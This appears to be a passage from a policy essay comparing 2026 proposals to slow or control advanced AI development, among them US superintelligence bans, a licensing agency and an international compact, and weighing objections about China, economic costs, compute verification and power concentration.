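Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that it would also criminalise existing AI. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Casar has called a narrower ban on self-improving AI a priority for the next Congress.

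Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and use of advanced models, and independent auditors inside each company would report to it. Khanna had shared a summary of the bill but had not introduced it as of 29 September, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026).

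Khanna's bill would avoid the main weakness of a trigger, which is that a government slow to notice a takeoff could miss the moment to stop it. Under a ban, slow decisions would delay the research instead. This advantage depends on detecting companies that break the law.

President Trump could veto either bill. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to restrain AI, and another of members from both parties who want faster adoption. Bipartisan agreement could therefore produce a law that speeds up AI.

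Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026. According to his office, it would commit countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain plans to seek agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency, so the compact does not yet bind any country.

| Proposal | Takeoff duration | Public knowledge | Response time |
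|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set in advance | Longer if the trigger limits research | Earlier if the reports are public | Weeks instead of months |
| Joint select committee | No direct effect | Earlier if it holds public hearings | Shorter, especially with a guaranteed vote |
| Kornbluh's proposal | Longer if the rules restrict research | Earlier, through incident reports | Shorter, through deadlines and default rules |
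| Pacing US companies | Longer, but pacing adds a year or so at most | Earlier, through published audits | No direct effect |
| Plan A | About a decade longer | Much earlier, through public research | No direct effect |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No takeoff while the ban holds | No direct effect | Shorter, because the ban is already in force |
| Human Control Over AI Act | No takeoff without approval | Officials learn earlier from auditors | Shorter, because the agency can refuse a licence |
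| Manchester Compact | No direct limit | Earlier, through disclosure | Depends on national laws |

### Objections to slowing AI

If the United States slowed down alone, China could overtake it. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead by four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. The United States could therefore slow down temporarily and speed up again if China came close. The project also warns that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China the same abilities soon afterwards. These are reasonable arguments for a short slowdown, but a longer one would need China's cooperation. According to Kornbluh, President Trump has said in China that the United States opposes "anything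 to control" the technology.

A slowdown could also delay medical cures and economic growth. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI, so a slowdown could affect far more than the AI laboratories. Supporters reply that people could keep using existing models, and might get more access to them if companies had to devote most of their chips to customers. *Introducing Plan A* argues that even its slower path could produce a cure for cancer by 2035. That would offer little reassurance if AI turned out to be much less powerful than the plan assumes. The rule on older models is easier to defend in that case, because its drawbacks are smaller when progress is slow.

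Verification is easier for chips than for ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have enough of it to develop the most advanced AI. Inside the United States, auditors could compare a company's records with what its chips are doing. An agreement with China would need new monitoring equipment, which *Introducing Plan A* expects to take one or two years to develop. If that work began only when a takeoff did, a one-year takeoff could be over before the equipment was ready. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a secret project about a 10 percent chance of reaching a TED-AI undetected before 2040. Such projects would become easier to hide as algorithms and chips improved.

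Slowing AI could also create new concentrations of power. Under Plan A, two governments would control almost all advanced chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments short of destroying computing power. The AI Futures Project replies that the alternative is worse, because a single company's leaders could end up controlling the only superintelligent systems. Plan A would let dozens of companies catch up, limiting the power of any one. It would do less to limit the two governments' power, and other countries would have little say in how fast AI advanced.
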